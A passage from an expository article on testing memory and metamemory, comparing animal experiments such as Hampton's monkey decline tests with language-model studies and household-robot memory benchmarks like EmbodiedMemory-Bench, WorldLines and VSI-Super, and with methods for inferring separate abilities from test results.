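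A wrong answer could mean that the robot never noticed which drawer it opened. To check, researchers could save a copy of the agent just before compaction and ask that copy. If it answers correctly and the summarised agent can't, either the summary left out the detail or the agent failed to use it. Reading the summary would usually show which. Researchers could also tell another copy, before compaction, that a question about the drawers was coming. If only that copy's summary mentions them, the agent can preserve such details but does so only when it expects to need them.

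Copying also lets researchers ask more than one unexpected question. A rat that has answered one may prepare for the next, but researchers can restore the same saved agent a hundred times and ask each copy a different question, which will be the first that copy has faced in the test. They can't be as sure that the agent's training was free of such questions. A model that has practised on many memory tests may have learned to write down all the drawers it sees in case it is asked about them later. *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* (Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal, 2024) raises a similar concern about animals, which may learn through repeated training what is worth remembering.

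Robots that produce only movements can't answer in words, so they would need the pigeons' procedure. In one task, they would learn to press a left or right button to report which drawer they had just opened. Then they would unexpectedly find the buttons at the end of a different task.

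## Knowing whether one remembers

If a robot has no record of which drawer it opened but must answer by pressing a left or right button, it will guess correctly half the time, and those guesses will look like memories. People can say that they don't remember, and psychologists call the ability behind this metamemory. In a test, metamemory means sensitivity to whether one remembers something, which a subject shows by declining a question or seeking information when it doesn't remember. An agent that can tell when it has lost track is also easier to supervise, because it can ask before it acts.

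### A test the monkey can decline

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Robert Hampton describes an experiment he ran with rhesus monkeys in 2001. The monkeys did delayed matching to sample with pictures, and Hampton lengthened the delay until their accuracy was between chance and perfect. He then offered a choice at the end of the delay on some trials. The monkey could take the test, which earned a favourite food if it was right, or decline and get a less attractive food for certain. On other trials, the test was the only option. On both kinds of trial, the monkey had to select an option before it could see the test pictures.

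If a monkey can tell whether it remembers the answer to a test, then when it is allowed to decline tests, it will mostly decline those whose answers it has forgotten. It should therefore be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take, since the forced tests include more that it has forgotten.

Suppose the test has four pictures, and the monkey remembers the sample on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest. Its forced accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 70%. Its chosen accuracy depends on how it decides whether to take the test.

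| How the monkey decides | Tests declined | Chosen accuracy | Forced accuracy | What the pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines whenever it has forgotten | 40% | 100% | 70% | Perfect metamemory |
| Declines 75% of forgotten tests and 10% of remembered ones | 36% | 88% | 70% | Good but imperfect metamemory |
| Declines at random | 40% | 70% | 70% | No sign of metamemory |
| Never declines | 0% | 70% | 70% | Unclear, as the sure reward may be too small |
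| Declines half of remembered tests and no others | 30% | 57% | 70% | A misleading cue guides its choices |
| Declines 80% of tests after long delays and 20% after short ones | 50% | 79% | 70% | Looks like metamemory, but the delay explains it |

The fourth row is ambiguous because guessing among four pictures still gets the monkey its favourite food a quarter of the time. If the sure food is worth less than a quarter as much to the monkey, it should take every test, even when it knows it has forgotten. If the sure food is worth half as much, perfect metamemory raises the average reward from 0.7 to 0.8.

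In the last row, half the delays are short and half are long. The monkey scores 85% after short delays and 55% after long ones, whether or not the test was forced. It has learned that it does badly after long delays, but it knows nothing about its memory on any particular trial.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. The most important control was a set of trials with no sample, on which the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Omitting the sample ensures that a monkey has no memory of one, whereas on an ordinary trial the experimenter can't be sure whether it has forgotten. The delay can also stay at its usual length, so a monkey that decided only by the delay would take the test as usual.

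But a trial with no sample is also odd, and a monkey that declines the test whenever something odd happens would pass this control. Flashing an unfamiliar light on a trial with a normal sample would help to show whether the monkey declines because something is odd or because it has no memory of a sample. Oddness can't explain why monkeys are more accurate on ordinary trials when they choose to take the test. Hampton suggests that alertness might, since a monkey could notice from its own posture or arousal that it had not been paying attention. Alertness could also explain the no-sample trials, but only if seeing a sample makes the monkey alert.

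### Other reasons to decline

The results of earlier experiments could be explained in more ways. In a 1995 study by J. D. Smith and colleagues, a dolphin pressed the left paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and the right paddle for any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it mostly for tones at or just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify.

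The dolphin may have known that it was unsure. Hampton points out that it may instead have relied on its reward history, having learned that tones in that range often brought no fish. It also wavered visibly on hard trials, and could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because all three were available at once and the tone gave it no strong urge to go left or right. Hampton calls this response competition.

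The monkey experiment avoids most of these problems. Hampton used new pictures every day, so a history of reward with particular pictures could not have guided the monkeys. They decided whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had no visible difficulty to react to, no answers to waver between, and no competing response.

A later experiment came closer to testing memory for events. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five pictures in a row, then two of the five, and rewarded them for touching the one that had come first. The monkeys were more accurate, and declined the test less often, when more pictures had come between the two. They also did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline.

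A correct answer earned two food pellets and declining earned one. A monkey that had forgotten the order of the two pictures would average one pellet by guessing, the same as for declining, so its only incentive to decline was to avoid the time-out after an error. That makes the selective declining more impressive. However, the two pictures were already on the screen when the monkey decided, so it could have reacted to how hard the choice looked. Templer and colleagues checked whether hesitation explained the results. The monkeys took about 0.2 seconds longer to decline than to accept, but their response times did not depend on how far apart the pictures had been, whereas their rate of declining did. The delays were also very short, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory for events long past.

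Monkeys can misjudge their memory too. Beran and Friedlein's *Monkey Judgments of Memory* describes a 2017 study in which rhesus monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to perceive, although ease of perception did not affect how well they remembered the pictures.

### Looking before choosing

Some tests let the animal look for information it lacks instead of declining to answer. In 2001, Call and Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes behind a barrier. The subject could choose only one tube, but could first bend down and look through them. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food was hidden. Rhesus monkeys did the same in later tests.

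*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) cites two results against the idea that apes just search until they see food and then reach for it. Apes that could use sound to find food looked less when the experimenter shook the baited tube to make it rattle. Apes also looked less when looking took more effort, but mainly if they already knew where the food was.

Response competition is harder to exclude, because an ape that knows where the food is may grab the tube before it looks. If so, better food should make it grab sooner and look less. Call's apes looked more for better food, even when they had seen where it was hidden, much as a person might check twice for a passport but not for a pen. Subias and colleagues still urge caution, since apes may look because they enjoy the sight of good food.

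A single look is poor evidence of forgetting. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that monkeys sometimes checked food whose location they already knew, and that only one monkey adjusted its looking to both the effort required and the food's value. The useful measure is how much more often a subject looks when it lacks the information than when it has it.

Evidence from other species is patchier. *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys* (Hampton, Engelberg and Brady, 2020) describes it as weak in pigeons and dogs, and strong but limited in rats. Capuchin monkeys do much worse than rhesus monkeys even on the same procedures. It is too early to say how much of this variation comes from differences between species and how much from differences in method.

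### Language models that can delegate

A language model can say that it is unsure, but it may be repeating what it learned from human writing about being unsure. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025) therefore ignored what models said about themselves and adapted the approach used with animals. He tested models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. His test used 447 hard science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form.

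Ackerman first made a model answer every question on its own, which served as the forced test. In the Delegate Game, the model then saw how well a teammate had done on similar questions, and could either answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate. Its goal was to maximise the team's score. Ackerman measured whether the model kept the questions it had got right in the forced test and delegated the ones it had got wrong.

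Many models were, to some extent, more likely to answer questions they had earlier answered correctly. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation, which shows how closely two things are related after removing whatever other measured features explain. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, so earlier correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in that decision.

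Correctness is a rough guide to confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how widely those probabilities were spread. The spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above that of the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models seldom delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others followed misleading cues, much as the monkeys did with easily seen pictures. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

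The Second Chance Game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question it had answered before, hid the old answer, told it (truthfully or not) that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers even when they aren't told they were wrong, so in a control he said only that the answer had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% when told it was wrong, the rate has risen by 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 37.5%.

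At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Picking at random would have changed 75% of answers on multiple-choice questions with four options, so a high rate of change isn't enough to show that a model knows what it would have said. Ackerman therefore looked at which new answers the models chose. On both multiple-choice sets, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini tended to switch to their original second choice without becoming more erratic. None of the simpler strategies he considered explains that pattern.

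A general reluctance to decline can also make a model look better at judging what it knows than it is. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments were right 90.7% of the time, the best of three proprietary models. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have done better by always saying that it knew. It claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 84% and 53%. Its self-assessments were right less often, at 81.9%, but they separated what it knew from what it didn't much better.

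### Could the question give the answer away?

In the Delegate Game, unlike in Hampton's experiment, the model sees the question before it decides whether to answer or delegate, so it might rely on wording that marks the question as hard for anyone. Ackerman adjusted for topic, length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Some models also succeeded when they could only reply "answer" or "delegate", which makes response competition a less likely explanation.

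Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how much of a model's apparent self-knowledge can come from the input. They did not retest Ackerman's games, but one study they re-examined had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity as it read them. After some labelled examples, the model could tell which group a new sentence belonged to, and the original researchers took this as a sign that it could monitor its own activity.

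Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' initial encoding, before any of the model's layers had processed it. In one version of the task, these classifiers did at least as well as the model. In another, the groups largely depended on whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers redefined the groups so that they no longer depended on the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group. The model might still be able to monitor some other part of its activity, but the original result is no longer evidence that it can.

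They found a different problem with experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices. Four models often reported an insertion when the researchers had only used a prompt to push them towards the concept. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what it was. The monkeys in the no-sample trials may also have detected only that something was unusual.

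The same approach would make a stricter control for the Delegate Game. Researchers could train a classifier on the full text of the questions to predict which ones a given model will get wrong. If the model's delegations predict its errors no better than the classifier does, they are not evidence that it used private information. Even if the delegations predict errors better, Singh and colleagues would want more evidence, because a simple internal alarm could trigger the right response without the model representing its own state. Such an alarm may still be enough to make a robot stop and check.

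### What a robot would need to be asked

All these model studies concern facts, sentences or inserted concepts, and none tests whether an agent knows that it has lost track of something it saw happen in a room. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), covers metamemory only in GPT models, which mostly failed to predict what they would later remember. Its discussion of metamemory lists no test with an embodied agent.

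In such a test, a robot could watch someone put a key in one of two identical drawers, do another job elsewhere, and then have to fetch the key. Before the drawers come back into view, it can either commit to one drawer, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or ask a person, for a sure reward of 0.75. Asking is the better choice only when the robot is less than 75% sure of the drawer. If it has forgotten, a guess would earn only 0.5 on average. The other job should be long enough that the robot sometimes forgets, since a robot that always remembers has no reason to ask.

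Researchers can make a better comparison with software than Hampton could with monkeys. They can save the robot's state just before the decision, let one copy choose, and force another to open a drawer. They would then know how often the robot would have been right on the trials it declined, which can't be measured in a monkey. To create a trial without a memory, they could erase the record of the key after the robot has watched it being hidden as usual. In another copy, they could erase an equally long record of something irrelevant. If both copies ask for help, they are probably reacting to the gap in the record rather than to the loss of the key's location.

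This test also needs controls for simpler explanations. The robot's decisions to ask for help should predict its errors better than a classifier that receives only the current image and the time elapsed. The robot should also rarely ask when the key stays in plain view. If it often asks even then, its requests may reflect uncertainty about controlling its arm more than uncertainty about its memory. As with the drawer buttons, a robot that outputs only movements would first have to learn from other tasks how to ask for help.

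An agent that keeps notes can easily tell when it has no record of where a key is, because it can search them and find no entry. It is harder for the agent to tell when a record is out of date. The robot that reached for the block's old place in the shell game may well have had a clear memory that was no longer true. To test whether a robot recognizes that its memory may be out of date, researchers could block its camera for a few seconds while someone stands at the drawers. The robot would still remember where the key was put, but it would have a reason to check whether it was still there.

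## Memory in long household and robot tasks

A robot that works in a home for hours collects many memories, and some become outdated as people move things. Suppose the robot sees a mug in the kitchen, a person then carries the mug to the bedroom in the robot's view, and an hour later the robot goes to the kitchen to fetch it. The robot may not have noticed the move, or it may have noticed but lost the record, perhaps because compaction left it out of a summary. It may also still have the record but have planned from the older one.

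A success score doesn't distinguish between failing to record where a mug was moved, losing that information, and failing to use it, though each problem needs a different fix. Researchers could separate them by questioning copies of the robot saved just after the mug moves and just before the task. Suppose the robot gives the correct location in 80% of trials right after the move and 60% an hour later, but fetches the mug in only 45%. Then it never recorded the location in roughly 20% of trials, lost it in another 20%, and had it in 15% but didn't use it or carried out the task badly. The 2026 benchmarks for long household tasks don't fully separate these stages, but some of their comparisons help to distinguish them.

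### Four kinds of failure

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) began *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* by reading 100 failed attempts by Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B at simulated household tasks from an older benchmark. They attributed 91 of these failures to four causes: 35 to forgetting visual details, 31 to not recording what an action had revealed (such as a locked cabinet), 18 to overlooking changes in the surroundings, and 7 to not applying earlier experience to a new case.

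That figure is a share of the failures, not of all attempts, and it depends on how the researchers interpreted what the agents did. If a robot walks past a cupboard where a cup had been in view, researchers can't tell from that behavior alone whether it forgot the cup or never noticed it among the other objects.

The new benchmark has 2,554 episodes in four groups, one for each kind of failure. The agent receives a record, typically 80 to 110 steps long, of what a robot did earlier in a simulated home. The record includes unrelated chores before and after the events that matter. The agent then gets a new task and has at most eight actions to complete it.

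| Group | Example of what the agent has to remember | Episodes | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | A laptop was among the things on the coffee table | 1,036 | 67.0% |
| Dynamic tracking | A book went from the bed to a box, then to the desk | 1,052 | 53.9% |
| Interaction failure | The top drawer turned out to be locked | 263 | 60.5% |
| Experience generalisation | The knife and the spoon belonged in the drawer, so the fork does too | 203 | 75.4% |

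Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average of the 16 models, at 64.2%. GPT-5.4 averaged 56.8% and GPT-5.4-mini 35.3%. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

In the standard version, the model gets a text record of each past action, its result and any notes on what was visible, plus a picture of the current scene only. Even the passive-observation tasks therefore don't require it to notice anything in an old image. The whole record fits in its context window, so it just has to find the relevant lines and act on them. In most of the 400 GPT-5.4-mini failures that Liang and colleagues examined, the model failed to use information it still had. They found that 61.3% began when the model acted on a belief that its own record contradicted.

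When Liang and colleagues added as many past images as would fit, GPT-5.4-mini's average on a subset of 800 episodes fell from 36.6% to 26.2%.

Liang and colleagues built an external memory that stores the latest known place and state of each object, a list of actions and their outcomes, and selected images with captions. When an object moves, the new location replaces the old one. With this memory, GPT-5.4-mini's average on the full benchmark rose from 35.3% to 58.9%, and its dynamic-tracking score rose from 25.8% to 58.1%. Another memory system, TeleMem, handled moved objects well, scoring 72.0% on dynamic tracking, but it scored only 4.2% on interaction failure, which involves obstacles such as locked drawers.

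### The right day but the wrong event

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated households over several days and logged what people and a robot said, moved and switched on. Many of its 310 memory questions concern facts that later events replaced. In one log, Bob's usual coffee time is 8:30 on weekends and 7:00 on weekdays. One night he sets the timer to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 7:00. When asked what time Bob had set by mistake, the model answered 8:30, because its memory system, Mem0, had retrieved the weekend routine but not the error.

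Zhang and colleagues compared five memory systems, including their own, ObsMem. Each could pass up to five records to the same language model, which wrote the answer. The table shows how often those records included one from a relevant session, what share of the necessary events they covered, and the score, from 0 to 1, that another language model gave the answers.

| Memory system | Relevant session found | Necessary events found | Answer score |
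|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 88% | 54% | 0.71 |
| A-mem | 84% | 36% | 0.58 |
| Mem0 | 82% | 38% | 0.55 |
| GraphMem | 81% | 24% | 0.46 |
| MemoryOS | 45% | 9% | 0.31 |

Four of the five systems usually found the right part of the log but often missed the event needed to answer the question. Finding that event doesn't guarantee a good answer, either. In a smaller test with 62 questions, ObsMem's answer score fell from 0.70 to 0.44 without the step that selects among candidate records. Removing only the step that summarises episodes left it with fewer of the necessary events than removing the selection step did, but a higher score of 0.55.

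ObsMem stores only events that the robot could have observed, and it separates what the robot saw from what someone told it. It also marks an object's location as uncertain when someone may have moved the object while the robot couldn't see it. A robot would need such a mark if someone stood at the drawers while its camera was blocked. When Zhang and colleagues stopped ObsMem from retrieving these marks, its score on questions about hidden changes fell from 0.28 to zero, but there were only six such questions. The logs list who observed each event, so the test doesn't measure whether a robot could notice events through a camera.

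Zhang and colleagues tested whether the memories helped with planning on 21 further tasks, which required about three remembered facts on average. ObsMem's plans scored 0.68, and the next best system's scored 0.54. With so few tasks, the difference is only a hint that better recall leads to better plans.

FindingDory, by Karmesh Yadav and colleagues, is closer to a navigation test. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using records of earlier interactions with objects to find its way back to places. *EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the goals can be conditional, ordered, or involve several targets. These goals demand more than remembering one location, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues list outside changes to the world among the things FindingDory tests. If nothing moves after the agent last sees it, the last-seen-place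 strategy is enough to find each object.

Keeping up with changes may also be what memory systems help with least. Wu and colleagues found that, in their benchmark for spacecraft agents, such systems helped more with retaining instructions and reusing results than with tracking an ongoing state.

### Finding the cause but not the next action

For EMBER-Bench, Cai and colleagues filmed 189 household tasks from a first-person view. Each video stops at a decision point, and the model chooses the next action from four options. In one task, a person is preparing a plate that needs at least 12 grapes, and someone else takes a few. The right action is to add more grapes, but Gemini 3.8 Flash chose to carry the plate into the living room.

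There are 548 questions of this kind. For 151 of them, there is a companion question in which the model gets the correct action and must pick which of four marked clips shows the event that made it necessary. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of 16 models, with 58.4% on next actions, 71.5% on causes and 61.2% overall. GPT-6 Sol scored 46.2% overall, while two people averaged 98.3%.

On average, the 16 models chose the right action 33.6% of the time when they had also found the cause and 34.2% when they hadn't. If they had used the causes they found, the first figure should have been higher. The models seem to have kept the information without using it. However, the question about causes names the action, so a model can find the cause by matching "add grapes" to the clip with grapes in it. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, the model may not have identified the cause when it chose an action without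 that hint.

Six models also received extra information on the 151 questions. A log of earlier actions raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points. Notes on what had gone wrong, and with what consequences, added another 13.0. In one example, the log records that an arm hit a clean apple on the table, and the note adds that the apple rolled onto the ground. The note would help both a model that never saw the apple fall and one that saw it but didn't take it into account, so the 13-point gain doesn't separate failures to notice events from failures to use that information. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 27% of the questions wrong with the notes, and those errors are harder to attribute to perception or memory.

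Cai and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores. When they asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to first write up to two sentences on whether an earlier event still mattered, its accuracy on the 151 questions rose from 47.0% to 55.0%. Two smaller models showed no clear change.

### Agents that have to look for themselves

All of these benchmarks give the agent a finished record, whereas *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) requires it to gather information as it acts. A robot that has to put a lipstick in a bag might forget which drawer the lipstick was in (a failure of maintenance), never search the drawers (exploration), or return to the old drawer after the lipstick has been moved (updating). Wang and Li measure each type of failure separately.

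GPT-5.5 performed best of the 15 models, completing 78.4% of 399 tabletop tasks and 82.5% of 189 indoor tasks. GPT-5.4 completed only 23.1% of the tabletop tasks. About 94% of GPT-5.4's actions were possible when it tried them, but 48% repeated something it had already tried, which Wang and Li interpret as poor maintenance.

The models may also have repeated actions because of how they were run. At each step, a model received the goal, the visible objects, the available actions and a list of its last 16 actions. Objects disappear from the description when they go out of view, and even the shortest solutions average about 22 actions. A model that saw the lipstick early on might have no record of it later, so reopening the drawer would be sensible. Letting the same models keep notes would show how much of the repetition comes from the setup.

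### What the agents score without a history

Liang and colleagues ran the most useful controls. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on the same 800 episodes, 200 from each group, with four histories: the full record, no record, the record with the key evidence replaced by something uninformative, and a short statement of only the fact it needed.

| Group | Full record | No record | Key evidence replaced | Needed fact only |
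|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | 58.0% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 85.0% |
| Dynamic tracking | 28.5% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 85.5% |
| Interaction failure | 19.0% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Experience generalisation | 41.0% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 58.0% |

The last column closely resembles the reactive controls in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, because the agent does the same task without needing to remember anything. In dynamic tracking, GPT-5.4-mini could nearly always finish the task once it knew where the object was, but it had trouble picking the latest location out of the record.

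On the interaction-failure tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.4-mini did just as well with no record as with the full one. Qwen3-VL-8B, the only other model that Liang and colleagues tested this way, did no better with the record (12.5%) than without it (18.0%). They conclude that success on the benchmark "genuinely requires memory", but their results don't support that for this group of tasks. An agent that doesn't know about the locked drawer may simply try another one first. Knowing about the lock isn't enough to solve the task either, since GPT-5.4-mini still failed more than half the time when told the fact it needed. These tasks take at least six actions and the limit is eight, so there is little room for error. Gemini-3-Flash may well have used memory to reach 60.5%, but showing that would require testing it with the same controls.

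Replacing only the key evidence was a stricter test than removing the whole record. In dynamic tracking, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 23.5% with the full record, 23.0% when the record lacked the key evidence, and 8.5% with no record. Most of the 15-point gain from having the record therefore came from something other than the evidence of where the object went, perhaps general information about the rooms.

Scores without a record can also show that forgetting doesn't explain a model's poor performance. RynnBrain-8B, a model designed for robots, averaged 3.6% on the full benchmark with a full record, while Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 10.8% on the subset with no record. RynnBrain-8B must therefore have some problem besides memory.

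In the corresponding check in EMBER-Bench, the 16 models saw only the current frame and averaged 26.5% on next actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the questions do need the history, but Cai and colleagues had already used several models to screen out questions that didn't. If some of those models were among the 16, their low scores partly reflect the screening. Nobody tested people without the history, and they might guess better than the models. The comparison in *WorldLines* includes no system without records, so it isn't clear how much of ObsMem's 0.71 a language model could score by guessing easy answers, such as a weekday coffee at 7:00.

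Common sense is a particular problem for memory tests set in homes, because people keep things in predictable places. An agent can guess that a fork belongs in a drawer without having seen a knife and a spoon go in. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5.5% on the experience-generalisation tasks without a record, which suggests that such guesses rarely succeeded there. But a dresser was the target furniture in 27% of the passive-observation episodes, and five types of furniture accounted for 77%, so an agent trained on similar episodes could learn to check those first. Putting objects in unlikely places, such as a fork in the bathroom, would help distinguish memory from guessing. Comparing the agent with a baseline that had the same training but no history would also help.

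Liang and colleagues also recorded whether agents went to a wrong place before reaching the right one. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 63.6% of dynamic tracking episodes. This figure counts visits to the object's old location together with visits to any other wrong location. Separating the two would show whether the agent was relying on an outdated memory, like the robots that lifted the wrong cup in the shell game, or did not know where to look.

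### Four hours of video reduced to four pictures

VSI-Super, a video benchmark from 2025, shows what can happen without such controls. The Cambrian-S team, which built a model for understanding long videos, designed the benchmark to measure what they called spatial supersensing, or building up a model of the world from a continuous stream of video. It has a recall test and a counting test.

In the recall test, a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours shows an object, such as a teddy bear, in four places one after another, for example on a bed, in a bathtub, by a sink and on the floor. The model has to choose the correct order from four options. This seems to require watching for hours and remembering where things were.

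Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, built a deliberately simple competitor called NoSense. It uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, and works as follows:

1. It takes one frame per second and scores each frame separately against the name of the object.
2. It keeps only the four frames that match best, in the order in which they appeared.
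3. It scores those frames against the names of the four places and picks the option that fits best overall.

NoSense has no map or language model, and it doesn't track objects from frame to frame. Its only information about time is the order of four frames. It was right on 98.3% of the ten-minute videos and about 95% of the four-hour ones, where it kept only four of about 14,400 frames. Cambrian-S scored 45.0% on the ten-minute videos and 40.0% on the one-hour ones.

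So a model could pass the test almost perfectly by recognising a teddy bear in a bathtub, much as it could pass some of the cup videos by recognising the odd cup. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that Cambrian-S's own score came largely from a similar shortcut, because Cambrian-S also stores selected frames and uses the question to retrieve them. Their result makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

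The counting test gives more direct evidence. The model must count the different objects of one kind, such as chairs, in a video that passes through several rooms. Cambrian-S predicts each next frame and treats a large prediction error as the start of a new scene. When a scene ends, it counts the objects in that scene and clears its buffer, then combines the counts at the end of the video. This works as long as the video never returns to a room.

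Udandarao and colleagues joined each ten-minute video to copies of itself. The correct answer, the number of different chairs, stays the same however often the video repeats. With two extra copies, Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6%, and with five, to 0%. The score gives partial credit for near misses, so 0% means that the counts were far off. The model's counts rose almost in proportion to the number of repeats, as if a room with ten chairs had sixty after six viewings. The score fell much less on the benchmark's ordinary videos of similar length, so length alone can't explain the drop.

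In terms of the three stages, Cambrian-S may have detected the chairs each time, but its counting procedure then discarded the information needed to recognise them again.

### What the benchmark's developers replied

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S developers before publication and printed the reply as an appendix. The developers called the experiments sound but disagreed about the recall test. They compared it to testing whether a language model can find a sentence hidden in a long document. Such a test, they argued, can still measure how a language model handles long text, even though a search command would find the sentence instantly. They wanted to test general models with long memories, not tools built for one task.

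They also said that a model was not supposed to receive the question until after the video, and admitted that their paper hadn't made this clear. NoSense is given its target, a teddy bear, from the start, which makes its task much easier than that of a person who has to remember four hours of video without knowing what will matter.

This is a fair objection to treating NoSense as a competitor, but hiding the question would not be enough to fix the test. A picture matcher could store a code of about a thousand numbers for every second of a four-hour video in less than 100 megabytes, then search the codes when the question arrived. The test would also need a limit on storage, or questions that four separate pictures can't answer, such as how to get from the bed to the bathtub. The developers' argument supports taking failures seriously, since a general model that can't find four distinctive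 pictures has a problem with long videos, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model remembers a space.

The developers accepted the counting result as a known limitation. They had left out repeated scenes, which are more realistic, because they make a strong, general solution much harder to find. They said they probably needed to add repeated scenes to the next version and were collecting real long videos to replace short clips joined together.

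A household robot mostly works in rooms it has visited before, so the test should include repeat visits. But if the rooms never changed, a model could pass by ignoring any room it had already seen. A better test would sometimes remove a chair between visits and then ask how many chairs are there now.

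## From test scores to a claim about ability

A household robot that fetches the right object on 53% of its trials may keep forgetting where things are, or it may remember but keep dropping them. Either problem can lower the success rate by the same amount, so the success rate alone can't show which one the robot has.

Burden and colleagues encountered this problem with agents they had invented for the O-PIAAGETS hidden-object tasks. Two of these agents each passed 53% of the tasks. One could keep track of hidden objects but failed nine times out of ten when there was lava in the arena. The other passed the basic and rolling-ball tasks and failed the rest. Averaging each type of task separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single task can require memory, eyesight and steering.

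### Comparing ability with demand

Burden and colleagues call their method a measurement layout. It starts by describing the demands of each task. For hidden-object tasks, these include how far away the food is, how long it stays out of sight and whether there are ramps.

The next step is to specify how each demand affects the chance of success. For a demand that comes in degrees, such as distance, the basic formula is

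P(success) = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The margin is ability minus demand. A margin of zero gives a 50% chance of success, a margin of 3 gives 95%, and a margin of −3 gives 5%. Ability has the same units as the demand, so an agent with a memory ability of five minutes succeeds half the time after a five-minute delay. If a task has two demands and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities.

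The last step infers the agent's ability levels from its passes and failures. It starts by treating all possible levels as equally or almost equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that would best explain the results. The method needs results from only one agent, and it gives a best estimate and a range for each ability.

Suppose a robot has to remember an object's location for some number of minutes and then travel some number of metres to reach it:

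P(success) = σ(memory − delay) × σ(steering − distance)

| Delay | Distance | Forgetful robot (memory 5, steering 11) | Clumsy robot (memory 11, steering 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 metres | 95% | 95% |
| 2 minutes | 8 metres | 91% | 5% |
| 8 minutes | 2 metres | 5% | 91% |
| 8 minutes | 8 metres | 5% | 5% |
| Average | | 49% | 49% |

Now suppose a robot is equally likely to be either of these. It succeeds after the long delay at the short distance, and fails after the short delay at the long distance. The clumsy robot would produce this pair of results 86% of the time, and the forgetful one 0.4% of the time. These two trials make it about 99.5% likely that the robot is the clumsy one. Failures with the long delay and the long distance would not help tell the robots apart, however many there were, because both fail there equally often. The real method compares all combinations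 of abilities, so it needs many more trials.

The example assumes that an extra minute matters as much as an extra metre, which a real study would have to check. It also assumes that remembering and steering don't interfere with each other. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, argue that benchmarks can detect separate object-related abilities but not a failure to combine them. If a robot remembers 90% of the time while standing still and steers successfully 90% of the time with nothing to remember, it should succeed on 81% of trials that require both. If it succeeds on only 50%, using the formula, we would wrongly attribute the extra failures to memory or steering when the robot actually has trouble doing both together.

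The method is also less reliable when demands have no natural units. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied it to 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks, using two language models to rate each question's demands. They had to drop prospective memory, remembering to do something later, because the two models' ratings barely agreed on which questions needed it.

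Another problem is that raising all of an agent's abilities has the same effect on its results as making every question easier by the same amount. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate baseline for each simulated agent, their estimates of its relative strengths had a correlation of 0.92 with the truth, but their estimates of its overall level had a correlation of only 0.12. Sharing one baseline across all the agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. Among six real language models, object permanence had the lowest average estimate of eight abilities, but that estimate was hard to separate from the others. Answering benchmark questions is also very different from searching a kitchen.

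### Thirty agents with known abilities

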